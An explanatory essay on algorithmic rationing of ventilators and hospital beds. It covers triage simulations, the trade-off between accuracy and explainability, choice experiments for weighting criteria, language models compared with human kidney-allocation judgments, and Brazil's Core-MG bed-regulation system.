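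In the ten hospitals where Hermsen and colleagues tested their models, SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients, predicting that 13.6 per cent of life-support episodes would end in death when 12.0 per cent did. It underestimated deaths among white patients, predicting 13.7 per cent when the actual figure was 14.5 per cent. Including age reduced both errors, since Black patients tend to become critically ill younger. Many states removed age from their protocols after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. A rule that leaves out age to protect older patients may therefore disadvantage Black patients.

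### Taking a ventilator away

Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, distinguish front-end triage, which decides who gets a ventilator, from back-end triage, which decides who keeps one. A hospital that practises only front-end triage has to make an irrevocable choice when it has the least information. After patients had spent 48 hours on a ventilator, every rule in the Bronx simulation was better at identifying those who would die anyway than it had been at the start. One version of the tree, which could use other illnesses as well as SOFA, refused nobody at the first decision and relied on reassessment. It did about as well as the tree that used SOFA alone.

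But withdrawal affects many people. With 180 ventilators, the tree using SOFA excluded about 192 patients on average, either by refusing them a ventilator or by taking one away. Its 31 additional deaths imply that about one in six of them would otherwise have survived. If first come, first served excludes people regardless of prognosis, its 42 additional deaths imply only about 130 exclusions. The tree would therefore deprive about 60 more people of a ventilator to save 11. Most of the 192 would have died even with a ventilator, but some would have lived longer, and the simulation gives no value to that time.

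Grand-Clément and colleagues note that ethicists generally regard withdrawing a ventilator as morally equivalent to refusing one, as Savulescu and colleagues do, but that withdrawal may distress clinicians more. There is a serious case for treating the two differently. A patient on a ventilator is already in a doctor's care, and to help someone else, the doctor has to end treatment that is keeping her alive. Telling her on admission that this could happen would weaken this objection to withdrawal but not remove it.

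A rule that withdraws treatment needs better evidence than one that only decides whom to admit. Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that a guideline no better than first come, first served may provide no ethical justification for taking a patient off a ventilator against her will. In their results, New York's guideline is only slightly better than first come, first served.

Official rules on withdrawal also differ. Li and colleagues report that New York's protocol allows it on the basis of SOFA, while Maryland's has no mechanism for it. They tested their network with and without a constraint against withdrawal. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* (Donat, Mellati and colleagues, 2023) describes a French COVID-19 protocol that used the same four priority levels for starting and continuing intensive care. A hospital therefore cannot simply adopt a program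 that learned its rule elsewhere. If the law forbids withdrawal, as Germany's voided law did, the designer has to add that constraint and retrain the program, because a good first decision depends on whether staff can reverse it.

Reassessment also makes small errors more dangerous, because under the tree a single SOFA point can determine whether a patient can lose her ventilator. Miller and colleagues mention criticism that SOFA can change enough within hours to reverse a triage decision.

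### Accuracy or reasons

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) sets out his position in order to reply to it. London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked, and that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine." He argues that patients need evidence that a method works, and that insisting on an explanation can make a program less accurate and so harm the people it is meant to help.

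Rueda and colleagues accept much of this for treatment but not for rationing. Someone who takes lithium hopes to benefit from it, while someone who is refused a ventilator may die so that another patient can live. The person refused can reasonably ask why. If nobody can explain the decision, nobody can check whether the program based it on something irrelevant, such as where the person lives, and it is harder to hold anyone responsible.

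They do not rule out opaque programs. An unexplained ranking matters less if everybody on the list will eventually be treated. The hospital can also explain why it adopted the program and which ethical criteria guided it, even if it cannot explain an individual result. They acknowledge evidence that the public may agree with London. In a study by Nussberger and colleagues, people valued both accuracy and explainability but tended to prefer accuracy when treatments were scarce, and most members of two citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants.

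New York's guideline supports London's argument. A clear reason for a triage decision is of little use to a patient if the reason is bad. Staff could explain the guideline to every patient, but following it at the first decision would have meant refusing ventilators to people with better prospects than average.

The decision tree is a harder case, because it gave up some accuracy to be explainable. It led to 5.6 more deaths than the unrestricted policy, which is a third of the reduction in deaths that policy had achieved over first come, first served. If the figure is right, five or six more deaths among 807 patients is a lot to accept for an explanation. But the researchers tested both policies on the same patients they had used to develop them. This favours the unrestricted policy, which is more flexible and can exploit chance patterns that would not recur elsewhere. Neither policy has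 the validated accuracy that London asks for.

Staff using the tree could tell a patient that her score was 11, that the hospital was refusing ventilators to everyone who scored 11 or more, and that few such patients had survived. Her family could check the six measurements and appeal if one was wrong. A Black patient with high creatinine could object that the score overstated her risk. Staff using Li and colleagues' network could say only that the program predicted a ventilator would do more good for others.

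The tree's reason is still incomplete because it does not explain why the cut-off is 11 rather than 12, which depends on the costs the designers chose and the patients in their data. Staff also cannot truthfully say that a ventilator would not have helped, since about one in six of the excluded patients would have survived.

The tree is the better choice on this evidence, because the unrestricted policy's advantage is uncertain and people can find and correct mistakes in the tree. A large advantage confirmed at other hospitals would be a good reason to change that judgement.

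Rueda and colleagues also want staff to treat a program's output as a prediction, not a decision. The tree does not suit this approach well because it outputs an action. The study does not consider staff overriding the tree, and if a hospital required staff to follow it, the tree would make the final allocation.

### What the simulations leave open

The largest unknown is what happens to patients who lose a ventilator. Grand-Clément and colleagues tested several probabilities of death for these patients and found similar patterns, but each test applied the same probability to every patient. In reality, a recovering patient may manage without a ventilator when a sicker one would not. The confidence intervals for estimated deaths under each rule are very narrow, about half a death either way for the tree, but they cover only the variation between simulated runs. They leave out uncertainty about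 excluded patients and about whether the results apply to another hospital.

The results also come from one hospital system in the first weeks of a new disease, before doctors knew how to treat it. The researchers say the model would need new data for each disease. That limits its use at the start of the next epidemic, when there will be no such data. The simulation did not include the time it takes to move a ventilator between patients.

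The choice of rule may matter more in some shortages than in others. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) simulated five ventilator protocols in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*. In the corrected figures Herington and colleagues published later that year, the protocols differed most when there was about one bed for every two patients, and much less when scarcity was milder or more severe.

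None of the follow-up work has tested a triage rule on patients in a real shortage. Hermsen and colleagues tested predictions at separate hospitals, an improvement on the Bronx study, but they too used past records, and none of their hospitals had rationed ventilators. Walsh and colleagues consider a prospective experiment with such rules unethical. Hospitals could still calculate scores for current patients without acting on them, which would test the predictions but not the effects of withdrawing ventilation.

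Walsh and colleagues have built a larger simulation from the records of 2,365 ventilated patients in New York City. It compares eight strategies, including New York's guideline, a lottery, and first come, first served, with 10,000 runs of each. They had not yet published the results when they described the simulation in May 2026. The main version assumes that every patient who is refused a ventilator or loses one dies. Other versions assume that 10 or 30 per cent of those patients who survived in real life would still survive.

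## Asking clinicians and the public how to weigh the criteria

The designers of the ventilator tree chose its penalties themselves, and those in Aachen set all four weights to 1.0. A hospital can instead infer the weights from choices that clinicians or members of the public make. Most people can say which of two patients they would admit, though few could say how many extra days in a bed should cancel out a better chance of survival. In a choice experiment, researchers ask people many such questions and then use a statistical model to estimate how much each attribute influenced their answers.

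### From choices to weights

The usual model, called a logit, gives each patient a score. It multiplies each of the patient's attributes by a weight and adds up the results. If patient A's score is *a* and patient B's is *b*, the probability that somebody chooses A is

P(A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. Software searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

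Of the two patients who needed the last intensive-care bed, A would gain 20 percentage points of survival and stay 4 days, while B would gain 40 points and stay 16 days. If an experiment produces a weight of 0.05 for each point of benefit and −0.10 for each day in the bed, A's score is 0.05 × 20 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.6, and B's is 0.05 × 40 − 0.10 × 16 = 0.4. The probability of choosing A is then 1.82 / (1.82 + 1.49), or 55 per cent.

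At these weights, one more day in the bed cancels out two points of benefit. B's 12 extra days therefore cancel out 24 points, slightly more than the 20 extra points B would gain. The designer of an allocation program needs this ratio. Doubling both weights would leave it unchanged, but 60 per cent of people would then choose A. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently people chose.

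An allocation program that uses the weights loses this information about disagreement. If it picks the patient with the highest score, it always gives the bed to A, although 45 people in 100 would have chosen B.

### Choosing between policies for British beds

People can also choose between whole policies. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested this with rules for giving critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. They generated 25 rules at random, each a small decision tree that scored patients by age and days waited. They then simulated the rules with British data on arrivals, ages and survival from April to July 2020.

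Participants saw the simulated results of two policies at a time: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and each of six age groups' chances of getting a bed and of surviving. Every option was therefore achievable, at least in the simulation, whereas an ordinary choice experiment can offer combinations of results that no policy could deliver.

Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rather than sampling the British public. They kept 193 after removing repeat entries and careless answers. Of these, 78 per cent were under 40, and about half said they worked in healthcare.

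Each participant answered ten questions chosen by an algorithm and ten chosen at random, with three unrelated puzzles in between. About half began with the random questions. The algorithm tracks all the weights that fit a person's answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. It searches for the question that will most improve the worst case, meaning the value of its recommendation to that person under the least favourable weights that fit their answers.

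Suppose only life-years and equal access matter, and a person's weights on them add up to 1. Policy X scores 0.9 on life-years and 0.3 on access, and policy Y scores 0.4 and 0.8. Before she answers any questions, X might be worth only 0.3 to her, if she cares solely about access. Y is the safest recommendation because it is worth at least 0.4, even if she cares solely about life-years. If she then says she prefers X, her weight on life-years must be at least a half, so X is worth at least 0.6 to her. If she prefers Y, then Y is worth at least 0.6. Either answer raises the guaranteed value from 0.4 to 0.6. The algorithm compares the 300 possible pairs of policies in this way and asks about the pair that gives the highest guaranteed value after the least helpful answer.

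In the last question, participants compared the policy recommended from the algorithm's ten questions with the one recommended from the ten random questions. About a fifth were indifferent, some because the two policies were the same. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the algorithm's policy and 61 preferred the other. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21 per cent advantage, the gap between 61 and 39 per cent. The algorithm selected better questions than random choice did, but nearly two in five people with a preference still favoured the other policy. The experiment also cannot show whether either policy was any participant's favourite of the 25.

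Johnston and colleagues found that 128 participants each gave a unique series of answers to the algorithm's questions, and took this as a sign of diverse preferences. But ten questions with three possible answers allow 59,049 different series, so people clicking at random would also have produced mostly unique ones. The whole questionnaire took six and a half minutes on average, which leaves less than 19 seconds for each comparison of two policies with 14 results apiece, so some of the apparent diversity may be due to rushed answers.

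The algorithm also produces a separate recommendation for each person consulted, but a hospital needs a single policy. Combining the recommendations requires deciding whose preferences count and how much.

### Modelling intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam

Two Amsterdam hospitals have asked their own specialists how to weigh the criteria, using a method called behavioural artificial intelligence technology. The method fits a logit model to the results of a choice experiment. Councyl, a company that grew out of Delft University of Technology, sells it.

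Two hospitals first used behavioural artificial intelligence technology for COVID-19 admissions. In *Behavioural artificial intelligence technology for COVID-19 intensivist triage decisions*, de Metz, Thoral and colleagues (2021) showed 25 invented patients to 30 intensive-care doctors and ten fellows (doctors training in the specialty). The factors that counted most in the 1,000 decisions included frailty, age, cognitive illness, the patient's own views on intensive care, and the unit's capacity to admit. Doctors at the two hospitals weighed most factors similarly.

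Because capacity was one of the factors, the same patient could be eligible on a quiet night and ineligible on a busy one. This is a realistic picture of how doctors ration beds, but a hospital would count the shortage twice if it used the model to decide who was eligible and then ranked those patients for the few free beds.

The later experiment concerned patients already in intensive care. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) asked doctors whether they would continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. Of the 75 doctors invited, 26 specialists and ten fellows completed all 25 cases. Each case described a patient by 12 attributes, including age, frailty, expected damage to the heart, lungs, kidneys and brain, and whether the patient would accept the likely disabilities.

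With three options, the logit adds a third term to the bottom of the fraction. Withdrawal has a score of 0, and the published weights give the scores of the other two. Take a 70-year-old who is moderately frail, is not improving and had a life expectancy of one to five years before admission. The doctors expect mild heart impairment and moderate lung impairment but no other lasting damage, and the patient's suffering is limited. If the levels of each attribute are numbered from zero, as in the study's list of criteria, the score for continuing is

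7.28 + 1.25 − 2 × 1.85 − 1.08 + 0.49 − 0.85 − 1.33 = 2.06

The terms are a constant, the lack of deterioration, two 15-year steps above the age of 40, frailty, life expectancy, heart and lungs. The same sum for a time-limited trial comes to 1.30. The model then predicts these choices, with two variations on the case:

| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, might accept disabilities | 63% | 29% | 8% |
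| Same patient, aged 85 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Aged 70, would probably not accept disabilities | 16% | 29% | 55% |

A doctor who enters a patient's details sees percentages, presented as the share of colleagues who would make each choice. Colours show which attributes count towards continuing treatment and which towards withdrawing it.

The percentages look more precise than they are. The model's fit, McFadden's ρ², is 0.25 on a scale where 0 is no better than treating all three options as equally likely and 1 is perfect prediction. Thoral and colleagues call this good. Their figures imply that the model typically gave a probability of about 45 per cent to the option the doctor chose, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A prediction of 63 per cent could also mean either that 63 doctors in 100 would always continue or that every doctor wavers. The model cannot distinguish between these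 because it uses the same weights for everybody.

It also treats every step on a scale as equal, so ageing from 40 to 55 counts as much as ageing from 70 to 85. Thoral and colleagues found that this was wrong for age and several other attributes, but kept the equal steps because they are easier to interpret.

Expected length of stay made no detectable difference, although doctors had asked for it to be included. Thoral and colleagues suggest that doctors distrust such forecasts. The cases also left out pressure on beds, so the doctors had little reason to consider who else might need the bed. A hospital could not use these weights to decide how much a bed-day should count in a shortage.

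The weights also depend on who takes part. One step of frailty counted 1.1 times as much as 15 years of age among the fellows, but only 0.4 times as much among the specialists. Only ten fellows took part, though the difference in how the groups weighed frailty was statistically significant. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the general public was more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw life support, and they recommend testing the model with the public and with patients' organisations.

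Neither Amsterdam study shows that the software improves decisions about real patients. Four of the 2026 study's authors own, co-founded or work for Councyl.

### Doctors who change their reasoning

Interviews in Japan suggest that doctors may make different trade-offs between criteria for different patients, contrary to the assumption behind a fixed set of weights. Mori, Unzaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Physicians in Japan Consider Patients' Social Backgrounds*, asked 12 physicians how they divide their time, tests and treatment between patients. This is a wider subject than bed triage, but six of the 12 worked in emergency medicine and one in intensive care.

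The physicians described three kinds of reasoning. In egalitarian reasoning, the doctor ignores social circumstances. One physician recalled with approval that a company executive and an older person on public assistance had received the same drip side by side. In contextual reasoning, the doctor adjusts the plan when a patient lives alone, cannot travel or struggles to understand an explanation. In responsibility-based reasoning, the doctor first deals with practical obstacles such as cost and transport, then considers whether patients keep appointments and look after themselves.

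Because the same physician could use different kinds of reasoning for different patients, Mori and colleagues classified the reasoning rather than the doctors. A logit model would average over these shifts in reasoning. Suppose a doctor ignores family support when choosing whom to resuscitate but gives it great weight when deciding who can go home. A single weight fitted to both decisions would be too high for resuscitation and too low for discharge.

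A designer can fit separate weights for different situations only if they know what makes doctors change how they weigh the criteria. Mori and colleagues found no clear triggers. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that doctors may be more egalitarian when treatment is urgent and life-saving. If so, fixed weights would be better suited to allocating the last intensive-care bed than to everyday care.

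The physicians reasoned flexibly but seldom wrote down their reasons, and an unexplained exception can look like favouritism. Mori and colleagues propose a one-sentence note in the patient's record or a brief check with a colleague. The study relies on self-reports from a small group of mostly senior physicians, and nobody observed their decisions.

### Language models as stand-ins

Language models learn from human writing, so they might seem a cheap substitute for a survey. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had answered the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The models, now superseded, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, and DeepSeek V3 and R1.

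The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was plainly the better candidate. They differed when criteria conflicted:

- **Dependents.** People favoured patients with more dependent relatives. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer, and other models were inconsistent.
- **Age and drinking.** People generally put youth ahead of light drinking, while many models did the reverse.
- **Trade-offs.** Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, however ill or however heavy a drinker. People would sometimes choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

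Under DeepSeek's rule, no advantage in health, however large, can make up for being older. Age therefore works almost like a constraint, although nobody decided to impose one.

The models also showed much less disagreement than people did. Across 14 questions, people chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while individual models did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it regularly but the models rarely did. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", changed little for most models.

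Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a small set of examples, brought the answers closer to people's. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent correct when it had to choose a patient. A decision tree trained on the same data scored 78 per cent, so the language model was no more accurate than a method whose rules people can read. The fine-tuned models did start choosing to flip a coin, but mostly on questions where the person had not.

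Newer models gave a different result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, some both with and without extended reasoning. Two patients needed a kidney and had the same prognosis, but one had damaged their health by smoking, drinking or taking drugs. About 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient who had not, while the models chose at random in 83 per cent of trials.

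The models held patients as responsible for their behaviour as people did, but rated it more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the questions. The patients here were identical except for one attribute, which the models did not use to choose between them. Offering a coin flip instead of a "random" choice made no difference. Most of the models were also new, so the questions may not explain all of the change.

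A model that disagrees with the majority is not necessarily wrong. Most of these models chose a lottery, which Emanuel and colleagues recommend for patients with similar prognoses. But the models differ from one another, which is a practical problem. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with the healthier past and never chose at random. A hospital that replaced one model with another could change its allocation policy without anyone deciding to.

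### Copied prejudice

A model fitted to people's choices also reproduces their prejudices. Before Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned the language models, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and afterwards about as often. If people are unfair to drinkers, the fine-tuning made the models unfair too.

Supporters of explicit weights reply that anyone can read and change them. In the Amsterdam model, raising the example patient's age from 40 to 85 lowers the predicted share of doctors who would continue life support from 92 to 34 per cent, even though frailty, prior life expectancy and expected impairments stay the same. A hospital that thought this effect of age unfair could correct it more precisely than anyone can correct a doctor's intuition, by giving every patient the age score of a 70-year-old. The prediction for this patient would then be 63 per cent at any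 age.

The reply is right about the attributes in the model, but a weight does not show why doctors gave it. They may have rated older patients lower out of prejudice, or because age helped them predict recovery in a way the other attributes did not. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explain why doctors considered a criterion relevant.

Prejudice can also enter through the information doctors type in. The invented cases did not mention ethnicity or income, so the doctors could not discriminate on those grounds, which is an advantage over learning from past admissions. But at the bedside a doctor has to judge how much a patient is suffering, and changing "limited" to "severe" in the example lowers the prediction for continuing from 63 to 42 per cent. If doctors overestimate the suffering of disabled patients, the result will be biased even if the weights are fair.

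Thoral and colleagues also warn that the software may reinforce majority opinion. They display percentages instead of a recommendation partly for this reason, and urge doctors to consider minority views. A doctor who sees that only 9 per cent of colleagues would continue may still hesitate to join them. If the hospital later refits the model to the choices of doctors who have been using it, the majority will look larger than it was.

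Once a hospital corrects a weight, for example by removing the effect of age, the software's percentages reflect what the hospital thinks colleagues should do rather than what they would do. Somebody has to have the authority to decide what colleagues should do.

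## The state bed-allocation system in Minas Gerais, Brazil

In Brazil's public health system, public managers have the authority to rank patients for hospital beds and exercise it through regulating physicians. Since May 2026, the regulating physicians of Minas Gerais, a state of 21 million people, have used Core-MG, which classifies patients by severity before a doctor reviews their requests. The state engaged a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte to develop the system. The laboratory had already helped build RegulaRN, Rio Grande do Norte's bed platform, and its researchers had used RegulaRN's records to predict which patients would die.

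### Predicting deaths in Rio Grande do Norte

Until April 2020, officials in Rio Grande do Norte, which has about 3.5 million people, allocated public hospital beds using spreadsheets, emails, phone calls and messages. The laboratory and the state health department built RegulaRN during the pandemic so that staff could track requests and available beds online across 24 public hospitals. They later extended it from COVID-19 to other illnesses.

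Barreto, Farias and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence applied to bed regulation in Rio Grande do Norte*, began with 47,056 bed requests from October 2021 to January 2024. They removed newborns, incomplete records and cases that ended in something other than discharge or death, such as a transfer. Of the remaining 38,023 cases, 17.4 per cent ended in death. The researchers trained seven models on 80 per cent of the data to predict which cases would end in death, and tested them on the rest. Because deaths were much rarer than discharges, they also created artificial death records by blending those of similar patients who had died, to keep the models from underpredicting deaths.

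The most accurate model, a version of gradient-boosted trees called XGBoost, was right 87.8 per cent of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that predicted discharge for everybody would have been right 82.6 per cent of the time. For every 1,000 patients, of whom 174 die, the published rates imply these results:

| Method | Deaths predicted | Deaths missed | False alarms |
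|---|---|---|---|
| Predict discharge for everybody | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 117 | 57 | 65 |
| Best neural network | 144 | 30 | 137 |

XGBoost missed a third of the deaths. The neural network missed a sixth, but about half of its predictions of death were wrong. Barreto and colleagues advise choosing a model according to what the regulating physician wants to know. They do not say whether a high risk of death should count for or against giving a patient the bed, and the models do not estimate how much the patient would benefit from it.

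A regulating physician could not expect even these results, because the models used information that did not exist when the request arrived. Their inputs included the length of stay, the hospital that took the patient, and the type of bed the patient occupied at the end of the stay. The final bed type was the most important input for most of the models, which is unsurprising given that 48 per cent of patients whose last bed was in intensive care died, compared with 7 per cent of those whose last bed was on a ward. To find out how well the models work when a request arrives, the researchers would have to retrain them without these inputs.

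RegulaRN already had a much simpler guide to who was likely to die. Its unified prioritisation score, known by the Portuguese initials EUP, runs from 2 to 8 and combines a simplified SOFA score with one scale for other illnesses and another for frailty. Deaths rose with every step:

| EUP score | Cases | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,572 | 5% |
| 3 | 7,279 | 15% |
| 4 | 5,468 | 25% |
| 5 | 5,485 | 35% |
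| 6 | 1,765 | 56% |
| 7 | 367 | 67% |
| 8 | 87 | 78% |

The EUP scores about 77 per cent on these counts, using the measure for which guessing scores 50 per cent. Barreto and colleagues report between 74 and 82 per cent for the seven models. The comparison may be unfair to the models, because the reported figures appear to come from yes-or-no predictions rather than graded risks. But the models also had the advantage of data on how each stay ended, and the EUP, which staff can work out by hand, came close to the best of them.

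Using the EUP to order a queue has a drawback, because the score rises both when a patient's organs are failing, which is usually a reason to hurry, and when the patient is frail or has other illnesses, which many triage guidelines count against admission. A previously healthy young person therefore scores lower than a frail older person with the same organ failure. The paper does not state whether a higher score moves a patient up or down the queue.

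The doctoral thesis behind this research, *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao ecossistema de regulação* (Barreto, 2024), also covers RegulaRN's COVID-19 and newborn cases, for a total of 72,422 records. Its best model for COVID-19 scored 91.6 per cent on the same measure. Barreto holds that the health professional's judgement should prevail, with the predictions as an aid. Both works tested the models on stored records, so they cannot show whether the predictions would improve regulating physicians' decisions.

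### Whether Core-MG uses these models

The state of Minas Gerais announced its partnership with the laboratory in October 2025, when the planned platform was called Regulação 4.0. In *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, an article from the state news agency Agência Minas, health secretary Fábio Baccheretti said that artificial intelligence would speed up the filtering and cross-checking of data to find a bed with the right resources. The use he described was searching for beds rather than predicting deaths. The developers were still gathering technical requirements seven months before the launch.

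By March 2026 Baccheretti was describing a larger role for AI. Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões* reports him saying that it would organise information and help identify serious cases sooner, but would not replace the doctor. The agency's two announcements from June 2026, after the launch, do not mention AI.

None of these announcements names a model or refers to the RegulaRN predictions, and it is not known whether Core-MG includes any of the RegulaRN models. The two systems could plausibly share methods or code, since Estado de Minas identifies the laboratory as the developer of the platform, but this is not evidence that a model for predicting deaths is used to rank patients in Minas Gerais.

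### From a hospital's request to a bed

The older system, SUSfácil, had been in use since 2006. A hospital that needed to transfer a patient filled in a report, and a regulating physician in one of the 13 regional centres read it. One physician, with 16 years in the job, told Agência Minas that she and her colleagues sorted patients into ordinary, intermediate and greater severity. If the report was incomplete, they sent questions back through the system.

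The physician then supervised operators as they looked for a bed. In its manual, the state health department (SES-MG, 2023) told them to consider whether a hospital could provide the treatment and had room, and which hospital normally served the patient's area under agreements between health authorities. In an emergency, those agreements were only a guide. Once the centre had chosen a hospital, it sent an online request to reserve the bed.

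Core-MG replaced SUSfácil on 19 May 2026 and moved the work to a single centre in Belo Horizonte, the state capital. A request now passes through these steps:

1. Staff at the patient's hospital enter clinical data in mandatory fields and can attach test results.
2. The system generates indicators of priority and makes a first classification of the case.
3. A regulating physician reassesses the request, considering severity, the type of care needed and the compatible beds.
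4. The system searches for free beds and for contingency beds, which hospitals can open when they are full.
5. A doctor at the receiving hospital reviews the case and accepts the transfer.

The first and fourth steps depend on hospitals keeping their information up to date. Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos* describes a bed map that the system updates three times a day. If the updates are evenly spaced, the map can be almost eight hours old, which is a long time for a patient who needs intensive care. The department's deputy secretary, Poliana Cardoso Lopes, urged hospitals to fill in the fields carefully because the transfer depends on them.

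The state's main argument for the change is consistency. Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* reports that each region used to regulate beds in its own way, so two equally ill patients could get different priority depending on where they lived. A nurse who manages requests at a hospital in Juiz de Fora praised the new system for letting the centre see which patient should come first. However, doctors at a single centre are less likely to know the hospitals. A physician who has worked in one region for years may know that a hospital listed as able to treat strokes has no neurologist at weekends.

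### Where the severity score comes from

The state has not explained in its announcements how Core-MG turns the entered data into a classification. The score could come from machine learning, from a fixed protocol that adds up points, or partly from a judgement of severity that hospital staff enter.

A fixed protocol fits the June announcements best, since they mention mandatory fields and care protocols but no learning from past cases. The department has also claimed that Core-MG did not change the clinical criteria. However, the laboratory's research on machine learning and Baccheretti's statement that AI would help to identify serious cases suggest that the system learns from past cases. The only public score, 6.8, does not match the EUP as RegulaRN recorded it, because RegulaRN's records contain only whole numbers, but Core-MG could still use a modified EUP.

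The way to contest a severity score depends on how it is produced. If a doctor at the hospital enters it, another doctor can examine the patient and correct the entry. If a protocol adds up points, the family's lawyer could repeat the addition, provided the state publishes the protocol. A protocol can miss a patient's decline if the test that has worsened is not one of its fields or already scores the maximum points. If a machine-learning model produces the score, a lawyer would need to know what data the developers used and how often patients with the same score had died.

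The announcements do not describe a procedure for appealing against a score either. A hospital can presumably update its entries, and the regulating physician is supposed to reassess every case, but neither step gives families a right to see the score, learn why it is low or get a second opinion. Relatives who think a patient's priority is too low can ask a judge to order a transfer, but a court order does not increase the number of beds.

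### What the regulating physician can decide

Brazil's national health policy provides for public managers to delegate their authority to the regulating physician, who then takes responsibility for regulating care. In Minas Gerais, SES-MG's (2023) urgent care guidelines likewise treat prioritising patients as a task for public managers, carried out by the regulation centres. Formally, then, the physician makes the final allocation with the receiving hospital's agreement, and a Core-MG score is a preliminary step with no authority of its own.

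Brazilian doctors also have an unusually strong form of override. Since 2014, the Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates the profession, has allowed patients in danger of death to be sent to a hospital that has no free bed. Only emergency regulating physicians may use this power, called *vaga zero*, or zero vacancy. The council wrote the rule for ambulance services and meant it for exceptional cases, since the receiving hospital then has to treat one more patient than it has room for. But the rule rests on the principle that a doctor may put a patient's danger ahead of the recorded supply of beds.

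How much of this authority physicians can exercise in practice depends partly on how much time they have. If 30 regulating physicians were on duty day and night, 2,500 new requests a day would leave about 17 minutes of a physician's time for each. With 4,500, the number the state reports for Core-MG, each would get less than 10 minutes, and that time would also have to cover patients still waiting from previous days. Physicians under such pressure will probably start at the top of the list and may not reach the bottom. They are also more prone to automation bias. A patient with a low score could then wait because no physician has had time to disagree with it. This raises the question of whether the score has in effect become the decision, which European courts have also had to consider.

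At a hearing in July 2026, Lopes acknowledged that staff without a university degree had at some point done tasks related to regulation, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*. She said this was not the department's current model. An audit could check her claim by comparing the user accounts that changed or approved requests with the register of doctors.

### The death in June 2026

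The psychologist who died in June 2026 had gone to hospital early that month with suspected gallstones. Her condition quickly worsened, and her doctors concluded that she needed intensive care. Her relatives asked a court for a faster transfer. After about five days a bed became available roughly 300 kilometres away. A plane took her there, and she died a few hours later. The death certificate gives septic shock as the cause.

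According to Tiền Phong, the patient's sister, who is also the family's lawyer, alleged that the system gave the patient a severity score of 6.8 when the family believed it should have been 10. By the family's account, someone with a score of 8, or even 6.9, would therefore have gone ahead of the patient. The sister also said that the score did not rise when the test results got worse, and that doctors had lost the power to decide how ill their patient was.

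The health department denies that Core-MG harmed her. It replied that staff had registered her immediately and that the transfer depended on her clinical needs and on which beds were available. It added that doctors still supervise regulation and that the new system did not change the clinical criteria or the process of searching for a bed.

The two accounts are at least partly compatible. If no suitable bed opened in those five days, a score of 10 would not have brought the transfer forward, even if 6.8 was wrong. But if suitable beds went to patients with higher scores, she could have missed out on one because her score was wrong, even though doctors were supervising the queue. In its reply, the department did not say whether 6.8 accurately measured how ill she was.

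An investigator could settle much of this with records of every score the patient had, including when it was given and the data behind it, and of the suitable beds that opened while she waited, with the scores of the patients who got them. The records would also need to show which hospitals declined to take her and whether a regulating physician had reviewed or tried to change her priority. Some of this information should exist, since the state claims that Core-MG records how long a request waits for regulation, how long the receiving hospital takes to consider it, and when the destination is settled. Doctors who can read her notes would have to judge whether an earlier transfer would have saved her. Tiền Phong reports no finding on any of these points by a court, an auditor or a medical investigator.

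The allegation about 6.9 raises a design problem even if it is wrong. A score with a decimal place can put almost every patient in a strict order, including patients whom no doctor could tell apart. Nobody has published evidence that a patient at 6.9 is in more danger than one at 6.8. With the three broad levels that physicians described under SUSfácil, both patients would probably have been in the same group, and a doctor would have needed a reason to choose one over the other. A program with a finer scale can preserve that choice by treating scores within its margin of error as ties.

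### Courts, prosecutors and municipalities

The legal dispute began before the death. In May 2026 a state judge, Wenderson de Souza Lima, suspended the new platform's rollout and ordered the government to reactivate SUSfácil immediately. State prosecutors had argued that the government should have changed systems gradually. They also objected that it had commissioned the software without open competition and that SUSfácil's data could not be transferred automatically to the new platform. The judge accepted that the abrupt change violated the principles of efficiency and continuity in public services.

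The order concerned how the government introduced the system, not whether the software scored patients correctly. It stopped Core-MG only briefly, if at all. The state celebrated a full month of operation on 19 June, and the system was still regulating beds in late August. Reports from those months leave it unclear whether a higher court lifted the order or the government found another way to continue.

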